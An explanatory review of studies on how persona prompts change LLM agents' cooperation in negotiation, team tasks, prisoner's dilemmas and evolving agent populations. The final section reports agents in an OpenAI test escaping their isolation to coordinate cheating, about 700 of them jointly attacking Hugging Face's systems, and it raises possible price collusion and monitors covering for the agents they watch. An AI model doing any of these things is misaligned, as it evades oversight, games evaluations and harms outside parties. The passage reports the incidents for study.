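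A persona will probably shift cooperation in the same direction in other models if its prompt clearly states whose interests the character puts first, as it did in three generations of OpenAI models and in Ferraz's 17 open models. The size of the shift is much harder to predict, because default cooperation rates have risen in some model families and fallen in others. Existing experiments support two possibilities for more capable models. They might follow their personas more faithfully, even when that means staying kind to a partner that exploits them, or they might protect themselves better, as GPT-5 did.

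## Personas in negotiation and joint work

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreeable agent and a disagreeable one can differ only in which of two moves they choose. Agents that negotiate or share a task also write to each other, often at length, before anyone gains or loses anything, so a persona might change an agent's tone but not its conduct. An agent can sound cooperative by offering thanks, praise and talk of working together, but it cooperates only when it gives the other side something, such as a lower price, an accepted offer or a finished piece of shared work. Sun and Zhang's steered agent, for example, wrote forgivingly but sent little money.

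### Teams in which everyone has the same persona

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, gave every member of a team the same persona and set the team one of three kinds of task. In coding, three agents wrote a computer game together. In research, five agents discussed a scientific topic and developed a research idea. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggled over a consumer product. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model had 30 research runs and 100 bargaining runs per condition, but coding covered only five different tasks.

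The persona prompt was a list of seven adjectives. Disagreeable agents were described as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Agreeable agents were given the opposite adjectives. In a milder version of the disagreeable persona, the agent was direct, candid, independent-minded and skeptical of consensus, and preferred efficiency to diplomacy.

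Another model measured tone by labeling each part of a message as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgment of someone else's contribution. In the coding teams, the disagreeable persona raised the share of disagreements from zero to 45% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 51% in Claude. DeepSeek's agents disagreed in only 10% of cases and mostly made more suggestions. In all four models, acknowledgments fell to between 5% and 7%. The agreeable persona had much less effect. GPT-4o's acknowledgments rose from 56% to 58%, and DeepSeek's fell.

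The next table shows how many milestones a team reached in coding and research, as judged by a language model. For bargaining, it shows the share of runs that ended in a deal.

| Task | Model | No persona | Disagreeable | Milder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Coding | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding | Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding | DeepSeek | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
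| Research | Claude | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Research | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research | DeepSeek | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bargaining | Claude | 31% | 0% | 10% |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargaining | DeepSeek | 18% | 0% | 7% |

Grok-3 is missing from the bargaining rows because it never reached a deal with any persona. The paper gives two values for some baselines, such as 31% and 40% for Claude's deals, but the pattern is the same with either value.

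### Rude programmers, working code

Tone was most clearly unrelated to outcome in coding, where disagreeable teams reached as many milestones as polite ones. This was despite hostile language in 43% of the disagreeable teams' labeled passages, with one Claude agent calling its teammate an "incompetent fool". Keluskar and colleagues' explanation is that a program has to follow the rules of its programming language however the agents writing it talk to each other. Research ideas have no such constraints, so a team that never settles on one produces little.

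The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that coding is protected is weak. Milestones fell by 14% to 27% in three of the four models. Only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant, but the intervals for GPT-4o and DeepSeek run from a modest gain to a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations, so a large harm is still possible. Ratings of the code don't settle the question either, because GPT-4o's code already scored 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 without any persona and couldn't score lower. Claude's teams also did fine on research tasks, which don't involve a programming language, so the model matters as well as the task. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) gave software teams personality and emotion profiles and found that the profiles affected performance on both of its tasks.

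The same doubt applies to the other traits. Keluskar and colleagues assigned high and low conscientiousness and openness to the coding teams and found no significant effect on milestones. But the test may have been too small to detect an effect, since DeepSeek's teams reached only 5.7 milestones with low openness, fewer than with the disagreeable persona. Neither trait made the agents quarrelsome, which is better evidence that the change in tone was specific to agreeableness. The researchers did not test extraversion or neuroticism.

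### Haggling without ever accepting

In bargaining, the disagreeable persona mainly changed whether agents accepted an offer. The agents negotiated through commands for offering a price, accepting an offer and ending the talks. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening price in 90% of runs, almost as often as agents without a persona (95%), but they reached a deal in only 1%.

To test whether disagreeable agents had simply taken their prompt as an order to refuse, the researchers told other agents never to accept an offer. Claude agents with that order never moved from their opening price, while disagreeable Claude agents moved in 36% of runs. The persona therefore had a different effect from an order to refuse, although both parties left with nothing under either prompt.

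Keluskar and colleagues conclude that high agreeableness adds little, because training has already made models about as cooperative as a prompt can make them. That fits the results for tone and coding but not for bargaining, where the agreeable persona raised the share of deals from 37% to 71% in GPT-4o, from 31% to 60% in Claude and from 18% to 26% in DeepSeek. In their summary, they treat GPT-4o as the only exception, but the confidence intervals for Claude don't overlap either. Default rates of cooperation explain these results better than a general limit on what agreeableness can add. Most of these bargaining runs failed without a persona, so an agreeable one had plenty of room to help.

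Giving both sides the same persona also enlarges the effect, because a deal needs two willing parties. If each party decides independently, a deal rate of 37% means that each is willing about 61% of the time, and a rate of 71% means about 84%. A 23-point change in each agent's willingness therefore changes the deal rate by 34 points.

Keluskar and colleagues used the milder persona to test how much of the harm came from insulting adjectives. It restored most of GPT-4o's research milestones but hardly helped Grok-3 or DeepSeek, and all three bargaining models still reached deals at less than half the usual rate. They infer that harsh words exaggerate a real effect of the trait. However, the milder description leaves out selfishness and distrust along with the insults, so it may describe a less disagreeable character rather than the same one in politer words. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026),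 a study of how agents choose partners, addresses this problem by giving every persona one strength and one caveat.

### One difficult teammate

Keluskar and colleagues cite meta-analyses of human teams in which the agreeableness of the least agreeable member predicts how well the team does. A small follow-up experiment put one disagreeable agent into a team whose other members had no persona.

The position of a single disagreeable agent strongly affected how some teams performed. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones with the disagreeable agent in the lead position, 4.2 with it in second place and 7.6 with it in third. A team of five disagreeable agents reached 3.5, only slightly fewer than the team with one in second place. In Grok-3's coding teams, one disagreeable agent in second or third place hurt performance more than three disagreeable agents did.

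In all six combinations of model and task that Keluskar and colleagues tested, the team with a disagreeable leader scored below the team without a persona, though in one case the difference was almost zero. The lead was the least harmful position for a disagreeable agent with GPT-4o and Grok-3, but not with DeepSeek. Keluskar and colleagues still recommend using a disagreeable agent as a critic in the lead position, because they say it can match or slightly improve on an ordinary team.

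### Whether there is a deal, and on what terms

In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) measured both deals and prices in 1,499 negotiations between GPT-4 agents. Each agent had a random level of each Big Five trait, from very low to very high. More agreeable sellers tended to concede more (correlation of .26) and gain less (−.26), but agreeableness had little correlation with reaching a deal (.05).

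Agreeable sellers also produced higher "joint utility", which Huang and Hadfi take as a benefit to both sides. Joint utility is the product of the two parties' shares of the money at stake, or *s*(1 − *s*) if the seller's share is *s*. An even split gives 0.25 and an 80–20 split gives 0.16, but the total amount of money is the same in both cases. The higher joint utility therefore means only that agreeable sellers divided the money more evenly.

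These results differ sharply from Keluskar's, where disagreeable agents made almost no deals. Harsh wording alone can't explain the difference, since Huang and Hadfi's disagreeable adjectives included "immoral" and "stingy". But they mixed those words with a dozen adjectives for other traits, and often softened them with "a bit".

A much larger set of negotiations shows the same trade-off between getting a deal and getting good terms. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals and left a better impression, but they got less from the deals they closed. In negotiations over several issues, where each side can give up what it values less to get what it values more, warmer agents still earned more overall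 because they closed more deals.

The warm prompts may have differed from the others in more than warmth, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one that assigned warmth at random. Warm agents may also have closed difficult deals that colder agents abandoned, which would lower their average terms even if they conceded nothing in the easy ones.

Human negotiators show a related pattern. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites a study by Barry and Friedman in which agreeableness and extraversion were a handicap in haggling over a fixed sum but not in negotiations where both sides could gain. Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance separately, because theories of negotiation recommend being friendly to the person and firm about the terms. An "agreeable" persona usually makes an agent both friendlier and more willing to concede.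 With separate settings, researchers could test whether a warm agent still closes deals when it stops conceding.

### People and agents in the same dispute

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with people. A buyer and a seller argue over a jersey bought online and have to settle a refund, negative reviews and an apology. The researchers compared 248 human conversations with 500 from GPT-4o mini and 250 each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They drew the agents' traits from the distribution found in people, to avoid comparing ordinary people with extreme personas.

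Agreeable agents scored lower in all three models, whereas no trait predicted people's scores. Agreeableness also made GPT-4o mini and Claude, but not people, less likely to answer a calm message with threats or accusations. It had no clear overall effect on whether an agent accepted an offer or walked away, so the persona again changed the tone and terms more than the chance of a settlement.

Part of the effect on scores may come from the design, because Kwon and colleagues made agreeable agents value the apology more, as agreeable people did, and an agent's score depends on what it values. The human result also doesn't rule out a weak effect, because with at most 496 people, the study could reliably detect a correlation of about .13 but not the .05 to .07 found for agreeableness in social dilemmas.

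### What ten conversations can show

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) tested the same personas in a refund dispute and a more cooperative "survival task". In the survival task, two agents begin with opposite rankings of five artworks to rescue from a museum fire and try to agree on one. The partner had no persona in either task.

Highly agreeable agents reached agreement in 20% of the disputes, and disagreeable agents in none. In the survival task, they reached agreement in 90% and 70% of conversations, respectively. The type of task affected agreement far more than the persona did. But the paper does not report how many conversations each percentage is based on, or which model was used. All 20 agreement rates are multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten conversations per condition.

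If there were ten conversations per condition, the differences could easily be due to chance. Comparing two agreements out of ten with none gives a *p*-value of .47, and comparing nine with seven gives .58. The 95% confidence interval around 90% would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. The researchers would have needed about 60 conversations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70%.

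Other traits had larger gaps in the survival task than agreeableness did. Anxious agents agreed in 90% of cases and calm ones in 30%. This difference would be significant on its own (*p* = .02), but it is much less convincing as the largest of ten comparisons. If the agreeableness figures count as evidence for a trait effect, then so do the neuroticism figures, even though that effect would be stranger.

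The size of the concessions is more informative than a yes-or-no outcome for each conversation. Agreeable buyers gave up over 40% of the refund by the end, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10%. In the survival task, agreeable agents moved 6 to 7 points away from their original ranking, about half of the 12 points that would reverse it completely, while disagreeable agents moved less than 3. This pattern fits the findings of Huang and Hadfi and of Kwon and colleagues, but readers can't judge its reliability without the sample size.

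### Telling an agent to cooperate

In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) assigned personalities to agents in negotiation role-plays where each party had an alternative to fall back on if the talks failed. An agreeable persona had only a marginal influence, and no other trait had a systematic effect. Without an explicit instruction to cooperate, however, the agents' success rate was 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than that of people in earlier studies. The publication is a one-paragraph abstract that doesn't name the models or give sample sizes, so these figures deserve less weight than those of the fuller studies.

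In Sakai's matrix game, by contrast, personas moved GPT-4o from never cooperating to cooperating nearly always. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sakai's prompt nearly named the move, whereas no price in a negotiation is labeled "cooperate". A negotiating agent has to work out what a kind person would offer, and a kind person may still turn down a bad deal. An instruction to cooperate leaves less to work out because it describes what to do instead of what the agent is like.

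Agents can fail to reach a deal without defecting. A party with a better alternative elsewhere is right to walk away, whatever its persona. Parties with goodwill can also fail to find terms that suit both, because that takes some bargaining skill, which an agreeable persona doesn't supply.

The measure matters too. A study that counts only deals can miss a persona that mainly changes the terms, as Huang and Hadfi's did.

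Conversation alone doesn't cancel the effect of a persona. Keluskar's bargaining agents talked, and their personas had effects almost as large as in matrix games. But their task came down to a single command, accepting or not, which made it resemble a game with two moves. The prompt also described the agents as "very uncooperative". A direct test would keep the persona, model and payoffs the same and vary only whether agents settle by choosing between two moves or by working out terms in conversation.

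### The best persona for a given person

In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with GPT-4o agents for 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. They randomly set each of an agent's Big Five traits to high or low. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the 7,266 ads.

An agreeable agent had no clear effect on quality for people in general, but it lowered quality by 0.29 standard deviations for conscientious people. A conscientious agent improved the text and images that conscientious people produced, and the text that open people wrote. It lowered overall quality for extraverted people by 0.39 standard deviations, the largest effect in the experiment. The best persona therefore depended on the partner, and neither similar nor different personalities consistently worked better together. These figures compare people at opposite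 ends of a trait scale, so the effect for most people would be smaller.

Ju and Aral tested 25 pairings for each outcome and say they couldn't have fully predicted which would matter. They corrected for the number of tests, but the results for particular pairings still need to be replicated with other tasks and newer models. None of the pairings reliably affected how people rated the teamwork.

Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X. When raters had scored an ad's text one standard deviation higher, the ad got 7.0% more clicks per view. Ju and Aral estimate that the worst pairing would reduce clicks by about 2.7%, but they get that figure by multiplying two separate results, one of which concerns only the text.

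The personas changed the agents' messages only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' measures of style. The change was much larger in Keluskar's coding teams, where GPT-4o went from never disagreeing to disagreeing almost half the time and still reached nearly as many milestones. A small change in tone can evidently affect the work more than a large one. In the three worst pairings, the agents questioned their partners a little less and took direction a little more. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have lowered the quality of the ads, since a partner who goes along with a weak idea doesn't improve it.

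## Populations of agents with different personas

In a large population, an agent meets many partners, and a persona that does well with one may do badly with another. The mix of personas can also change, because the people and companies that operate agents may copy whichever persona earns the most. Whether cooperation lasts then depends on whether cooperative or defecting personas profit more from it.

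### Kindness and reciprocity in a mixed population

Suppose every agent in a large population plays ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with randomly chosen partners. A share *p* of the agents always cooperates and the rest always defect. A cooperator earns 30 points from another cooperator and nothing from a defector, for an average of 30*p* per game. A defector earns 50 from a cooperator and 10 from another defector, for an average of 10 + 40*p*. Defectors therefore always lead, by 10 + 10*p* points per game, and their lead grows as *p* rises.

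If the cooperators instead play tit for tat and make up a share *q* of the population, they earn 30 points against each other and 9 against a defector, for an average of 9 + 21*q*. Defectors earn 14 against tit-for-tat players and 10 against each other, for an average of 10 + 4*q*. The tit-for-tat players earn more on average once *q* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%.

Adding agents that always cooperate makes this harder. If they make up a share *a*, tit for tat earns more than constant defection only when

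*q* > (1 + 19*a*)/17.

With no unconditional cooperators, tit for tat players must make up 6% of the population to outscore defectors. If a fifth of the population cooperates unconditionally, the required share rises to 28%. If more than four ninths do, defectors score higher even when everyone else plays tit for tat. So an agreeable persona that makes agents easy to exploit can raise a population's cooperation rate at first but still leave it more vulnerable to defectors.

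These figures assume that nobody makes mistakes, chooses partners or changes strategy, although people in groups sorted by trait did change strategy with experience.

### Sixteen personality types

*NetworkGames* tested a mixed population, mostly with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, chosen over Big Five scores because either-or categories are easier to put in a prompt. Many psychologists doubt that the types are valid, so the results are best read as describing the 16 prompts rather than kinds of people.

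Every type played every other in ten trials of 20 rounds each, with the standard payoffs. Agents cooperated 49% of the time on average, but feeling types cooperated far more than thinking types, and the thinking types took advantage of this. The contrast was sharpest between intuitive thinkers (such as INTJ) and intuitive feelers (such as INFJ). Within these groups, thinkers mostly defected against each other, while feelers mostly cooperated. When a thinker met a feeler, the thinker tended to defect while the feeler kept cooperating. Over all pairings, thinking types earned 45.5 points per match and feeling types 41.2.

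With Gemma 3 4B, another small model, the feeling types scored higher than the thinking types, 35.5 points to 31.5. The feeling types cooperated 58% of the time and the thinking types only 2%, so Gemma's thinking types were, if anything, more selfish than Llama's.

The worked example suggests that Gemma's feeling types were choosier than Llama's about whom they cooperated with, and that this was enough to reverse the ranking. Half of each type's partners were feeling types. Llama's feeling types cooperated 76% of the time overall, so they must have cooperated in at least 53% of rounds with thinking types, who seldom cooperated in return. Gemma's intuitive feelers almost always cooperated with one another. If its other feeling types did too, Gemma's feeling types cooperated in only about 16% of rounds with thinking types.

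This may not have been reciprocity, because the prompt told each agent its partner's type. When the researcher removed the record of earlier moves, Llama's average cooperation hardly changed. Agents without a persona also treated partners according to the stereotype of the partner's type. Deciding whether to cooperate based on a partner's label protects an agent only if the label is accurate, and an operator could easily label a defecting agent as kind.

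### Neighbors and hubs

*NetworkGames* then placed 50 agents of mixed types on networks, where each agent played only its neighbors. The prompt now included the share of neighbors that had cooperated in the previous round. The table shows how often both agents on a link cooperated, in three runs with different random networks and placements. The last column gives the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbors of an agent are also neighbors of each other.

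| Network | First run | Second run | Third run | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (everyone has four neighbors) | 48% | 65% | 52% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, few links rewired | 46% | 63% | 51% | 0.34 |
| Small-world, many links rewired | 37% | 58% | 48% | 0.14 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have many links) | 42% | 55% | 46% | 0.26 |

The study's explanation is that tight local clusters protect cooperators, while shortcuts across the network let exploiters reach them. But the regular network had the most cooperation and the least clustering, which contradicts this explanation. A ring in which each of 50 agents is linked to its four nearest neighbors would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5, so the "regular" network was probably a random one in which every agent had the same number of links. The order of the first three networks was the same in every run, but the differences between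 runs were mostly larger than those between network shapes.

On the scale-free network, the researcher gave the five best-connected agents, or hubs, the same type and left the other 45 mixed. With ESFJ hubs, a sociable feeling type, mutual cooperation rose from 43.8% to 67.5%. With ENTJ hubs, a commanding thinking type, it fell to 28.0%. Two repeats gave the same order. Across the three runs, ESFJ hubs raised cooperation by 6 to 24 points, while ENTJ hubs lowered it more consistently, by 16 to 22 points.

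Some of this is arithmetic, because hubs take part in many of the links. In the first run, the gap between the two kinds of hub amounts to about 38 of the network's 96 links. The ESFJ prompt also describes the agent as valuing cooperation, which comes close to telling it to cooperate. But the hubs may also have influenced other agents' choices. Removing the information about neighbors lowered cooperation on the networks from about 45% to 25%, which suggests that agents responded to what they read about the behavior around them. An operator who can check only a few agents should probably start with the best-connected ones.

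### When success decides which personas spread

The agents' types on these networks were fixed. In other experiments, agents that earn more leave more copies of themselves, so a population can become kinder or more selfish without anyone planning it.

Suzuki and Arita's early study, *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior* (2023), treated a one-sentence personality description as a gene. Llama 2 read each description and chose a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, which gave the agent a complete strategy. Thirty agents played one another in 20-round matches, with a 5% chance that any move would flip. Descriptions whose agents earned more got more copies in the next generation. In about 5% of the copies, the model rewrote the description to be slightly more cooperative or more selfish.

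Cooperation never settled at a stable level. In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe most fully, it stayed near 20% for about 300 generations, climbed above 70%, collapsed to about 10% and had begun to recover by the end of the 1,000 generations. One would expect this pattern if agents with kind descriptions spread among reciprocators until there were enough of them for selfish agents to exploit and become common again.

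The words in the descriptions fit that account. Agents described as "team-oriented" cooperated while their partner defected in 79% of rounds. "Thrill-seeker" agents defected while their partner cooperated in 71% of rounds. They averaged 4.01 points, the highest for any word and just above the 4 points for mutual cooperation. But a word may occur in only a few descriptions, and its average payoff depends on which other agents were in the population at the time, since a thrill-seeker can't earn 4 points a round among other thrill-seekers.

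In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each, and then turned these into computer programs. Each of 12 agents had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for every 1,000-round match. After each set of matches, they copied one agent and used the copy to replace an agent chosen at random. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied. They repeated this process until all 12 agents shared an attitude.

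In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. The ranges cover the models and three prompt styles. "Errors" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping. If attitude made no difference, the aggressive attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

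| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no errors | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| Balanced, errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Aggressive majority, no errors | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Aggressive majority, errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Aggressive strategies were at a disadvantage in every population without errors, although only barely in some. Neutral strategies mostly played like cooperative ones, cooperating first and then roughly following tit for tat. The models therefore produced the conditional cooperators that the worked example needs, even without being prompted to cooperate.

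This can be fragile. With the plainest prompt and an aggressive majority, GPT-4o's aggressive attitude took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share, because aggressive and cooperative agents could each expect 1.94 points per round in a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. With the same numbers of agents, tit for tat would have scored well above constant defection. But GPT-4o's aggressive strategies sometimes cooperated with one another, and they outscored cooperative ones when they met.

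Errors helped aggressive agents in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make deliberate ones harder to recognize. Errors also hurt reciprocators directly by starting chains of retaliation, so a population that makes mistakes needs forgiveness as well as reciprocity. Two tit-for-tat players whose moves flip 10% of the time average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Claude 3.5's cooperative strategies scored even less against each other with the plain prompt, averaging 2.07 points. They averaged 2.51 when the prompt described the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, so some framings seem to produce more forgiving play.

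Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its strategy also made the aggressive attitude win more often, sometimes by a wide margin. With an aggressive majority and no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive attitude won 12% of runs with the plain prompt and 59% after revision. However, the revised strategies were much less aggressive. They earned 2.43 points per round against one another, while the unrevised ones earned 1.00, the payoff for constant mutual defection. A population can thus become uniformly "aggressive" and still cooperate most of the time.

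### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Both of these experiments used pairs of players, so a reciprocator could withhold cooperation from the one agent that defected. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents instead played 20-round games in groups. They saw how many members had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so reciprocators could not single out defectors.

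The study simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude. The "collective" attitude covered words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and the "selfish" attitude covered words such as "opportunistic". The models had written 512 strategies for each combination of model and attitude in each of three games. The games were a public goods game, a game in which the group avoided a disaster if at least half its members contributed, and a game in which members harvested a shared resource that regrew.

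After each set of games, every user compared results with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if both had earned the same, and rose to at most 73% if the other user had earned more. Small random changes kept every combination of model and attitude in the population. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Efficiency runs from 0% for the worst possible group result to 100% for the best.

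| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and the results were very poor. The payoffs in the public goods game partly explain this. The multiplier was 2, so an agent that contributed one coin got half of it back in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. An agent therefore gained 0.5 coins per round by free riding in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

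Collective agents are also more likely to be grouped together by chance when groups are small. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, a collective agent in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance that its three partners are also collective. Such groups do very well, and other users copy them. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are collective is practically zero.

Results depended on the model as well as the attitude. When the researchers tested the public goods strategies against every possible history of a short four-player game, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies cooperated about two thirds of the time and Gemini's only 39%. Gemini's collective strategies mostly cooperated only if all three partners had cooperated. Yet groups made up only of Gemini's selfish strategies did fairly well in that game, whereas groups of GPT's selfish strategies got nearly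 the worst possible result.

Zúñiga Bolívar points out that these results seem to conflict with the success of cooperation among 12 agents. The difference in games may be enough to explain the conflict. A reciprocator playing in pairs punishes only the defector, but one that stops cooperating in a large anonymous group hurts the other cooperators just as much. The experiments also differed in population size (12 and 512 agents) and in their rules for copying, and either difference could matter.

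### What operators gain from a selfish persona

Operators are also playing a game when they choose personas for their agents. In the large groups, each operator did better by switching to a selfish agent, although everyone would have done better if nobody had switched. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that slows down when overloaded. An operator whose assistant limits its use of the service leaves more capacity for the others and gets little in return.

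The incentive to deploy selfish agents depends on how the other agents respond, and it can disappear when agents play in pairs. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned less than its cooperative ones against every kind of partner, as long as the prompt included self-criticism or a realistic story, so an operator would have had no reason to choose them. In *NetworkGames*, the incentive differed by model. An operator who wanted points should have picked a thinking type with Llama and a feeling type with Gemma.

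The simulation leaves out reasons that might hold operators back, such as brand loyalty or the trouble of switching. It also leaves out reputations, communication and rules, which Willis and colleagues recommend for large deployments. But people who object to selfishness in themselves may feel differently about an agent that haggles or queues for them, and they may not know how it behaves. Users in the simulation could see one another's results and choice of attitude, but not the strategies that produced the results.

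### Thousands of copies

Unlike any human population, a population of agents can consist of copies, because an operator can run the same persona prompt thousands of times. Even agents with different personas may share a model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) used the same model throughout each population, but cautions that populations that mix models are far more likely in practice.

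Copies of an agent tend to make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of mistaking a partner's harmless move for a defection. If they err independently, the number who retaliate will nearly always be between 80 and 120, and the other 900 or so will keep cooperating. If 1,000 copies of an agent face the same situation and always err together, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all of them retaliate. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their replies vary and their histories differ.

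Small changes by the operator can also have large effects. In Ye's experiment, rewriting GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph into a list cut cooperation between two copies by 76 points. An operator who made that change just to tidy the prompt would alter the whole population at once, which doesn't happen in human populations. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also warned that behavioral tendencies of current models can cause unexpected failures in systems of agents.

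In principle, being copies could help agents cooperate. If two copies always make the same move, they either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each, so cooperating is better. The selfish agents in *NetworkGames* did not behave as if they had reasoned this way. Gemma's intuitive thinkers almost never cooperated with agents of their own type, even though they knew their partner's type and ran on the same model.

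### Agents that gave up their own chances

Outside games, agents have also helped one another at risk to themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents risked failing their own task to gather information that would help the rest.

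This resembles a contribution to a public good, since the agent that took the risk gained little and the others could all use what it learned. However, that agent often had little to lose. Some agents recruited others that had nearly used up their allotted time or computing power, or argued that an agent's own score was already lost. One agent gave up a planned experiment because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

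The agents do not seem to have been given personas. METR describes their instructions as the test tasks themselves and mentions no assigned personality. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal research model. One researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behavior. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records and warns that these agents' summaries may be too charitable.

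In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three possible explanations. The models may give in to repeated requests because they were trained to be agreeable, they may have learned from examples of solidarity in human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. The remark about collaboration in training gives some support to the third explanation, and the pressure from recruiters is consistent with the first.

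Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, raise another possibility, that the agents regarded the whole group as one self. If so, giving up a single run was not a sacrifice for others. The behavior would then be a poor match for human altruism, but a natural result of running so many copies.

Their own experiments show that models without an assigned persona will help other agents even when doing so sets back their own work. In one, an agent had just enough time on a shared computing system to finish its jobs when a second agent arrived and could not run anything. Grok 4.3 gave up its places in the queue most often, although it almost never comforted an agent in distress. Claude Opus 4.8 offered comfort more readily than it gave up resources. As in negotiations, a kind tone did not reliably predict what an agent would give.

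Claude and Gemini also treated agents from their own model family better than others, while Grok treated its own family worse. The average difference was at most 13 points for any one model. In a population that mixes models from several companies, which agents cooperate with each other may therefore depend on their models as well as their personas.

More cooperation among agents can also be worse for people outside the group. About 700 of the agents in OpenAI's test went on to attack the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and they managed it by working together. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* mentions the more ordinary danger that agents representing different firms might collude on prices. Cassel and colleagues worry that when a safety system uses one model to monitor another, a monitor that cares about the agent it is watching might cover for it. An operator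 might want agents to cooperate readily with their teammates but not with the agents they are supposed to check.
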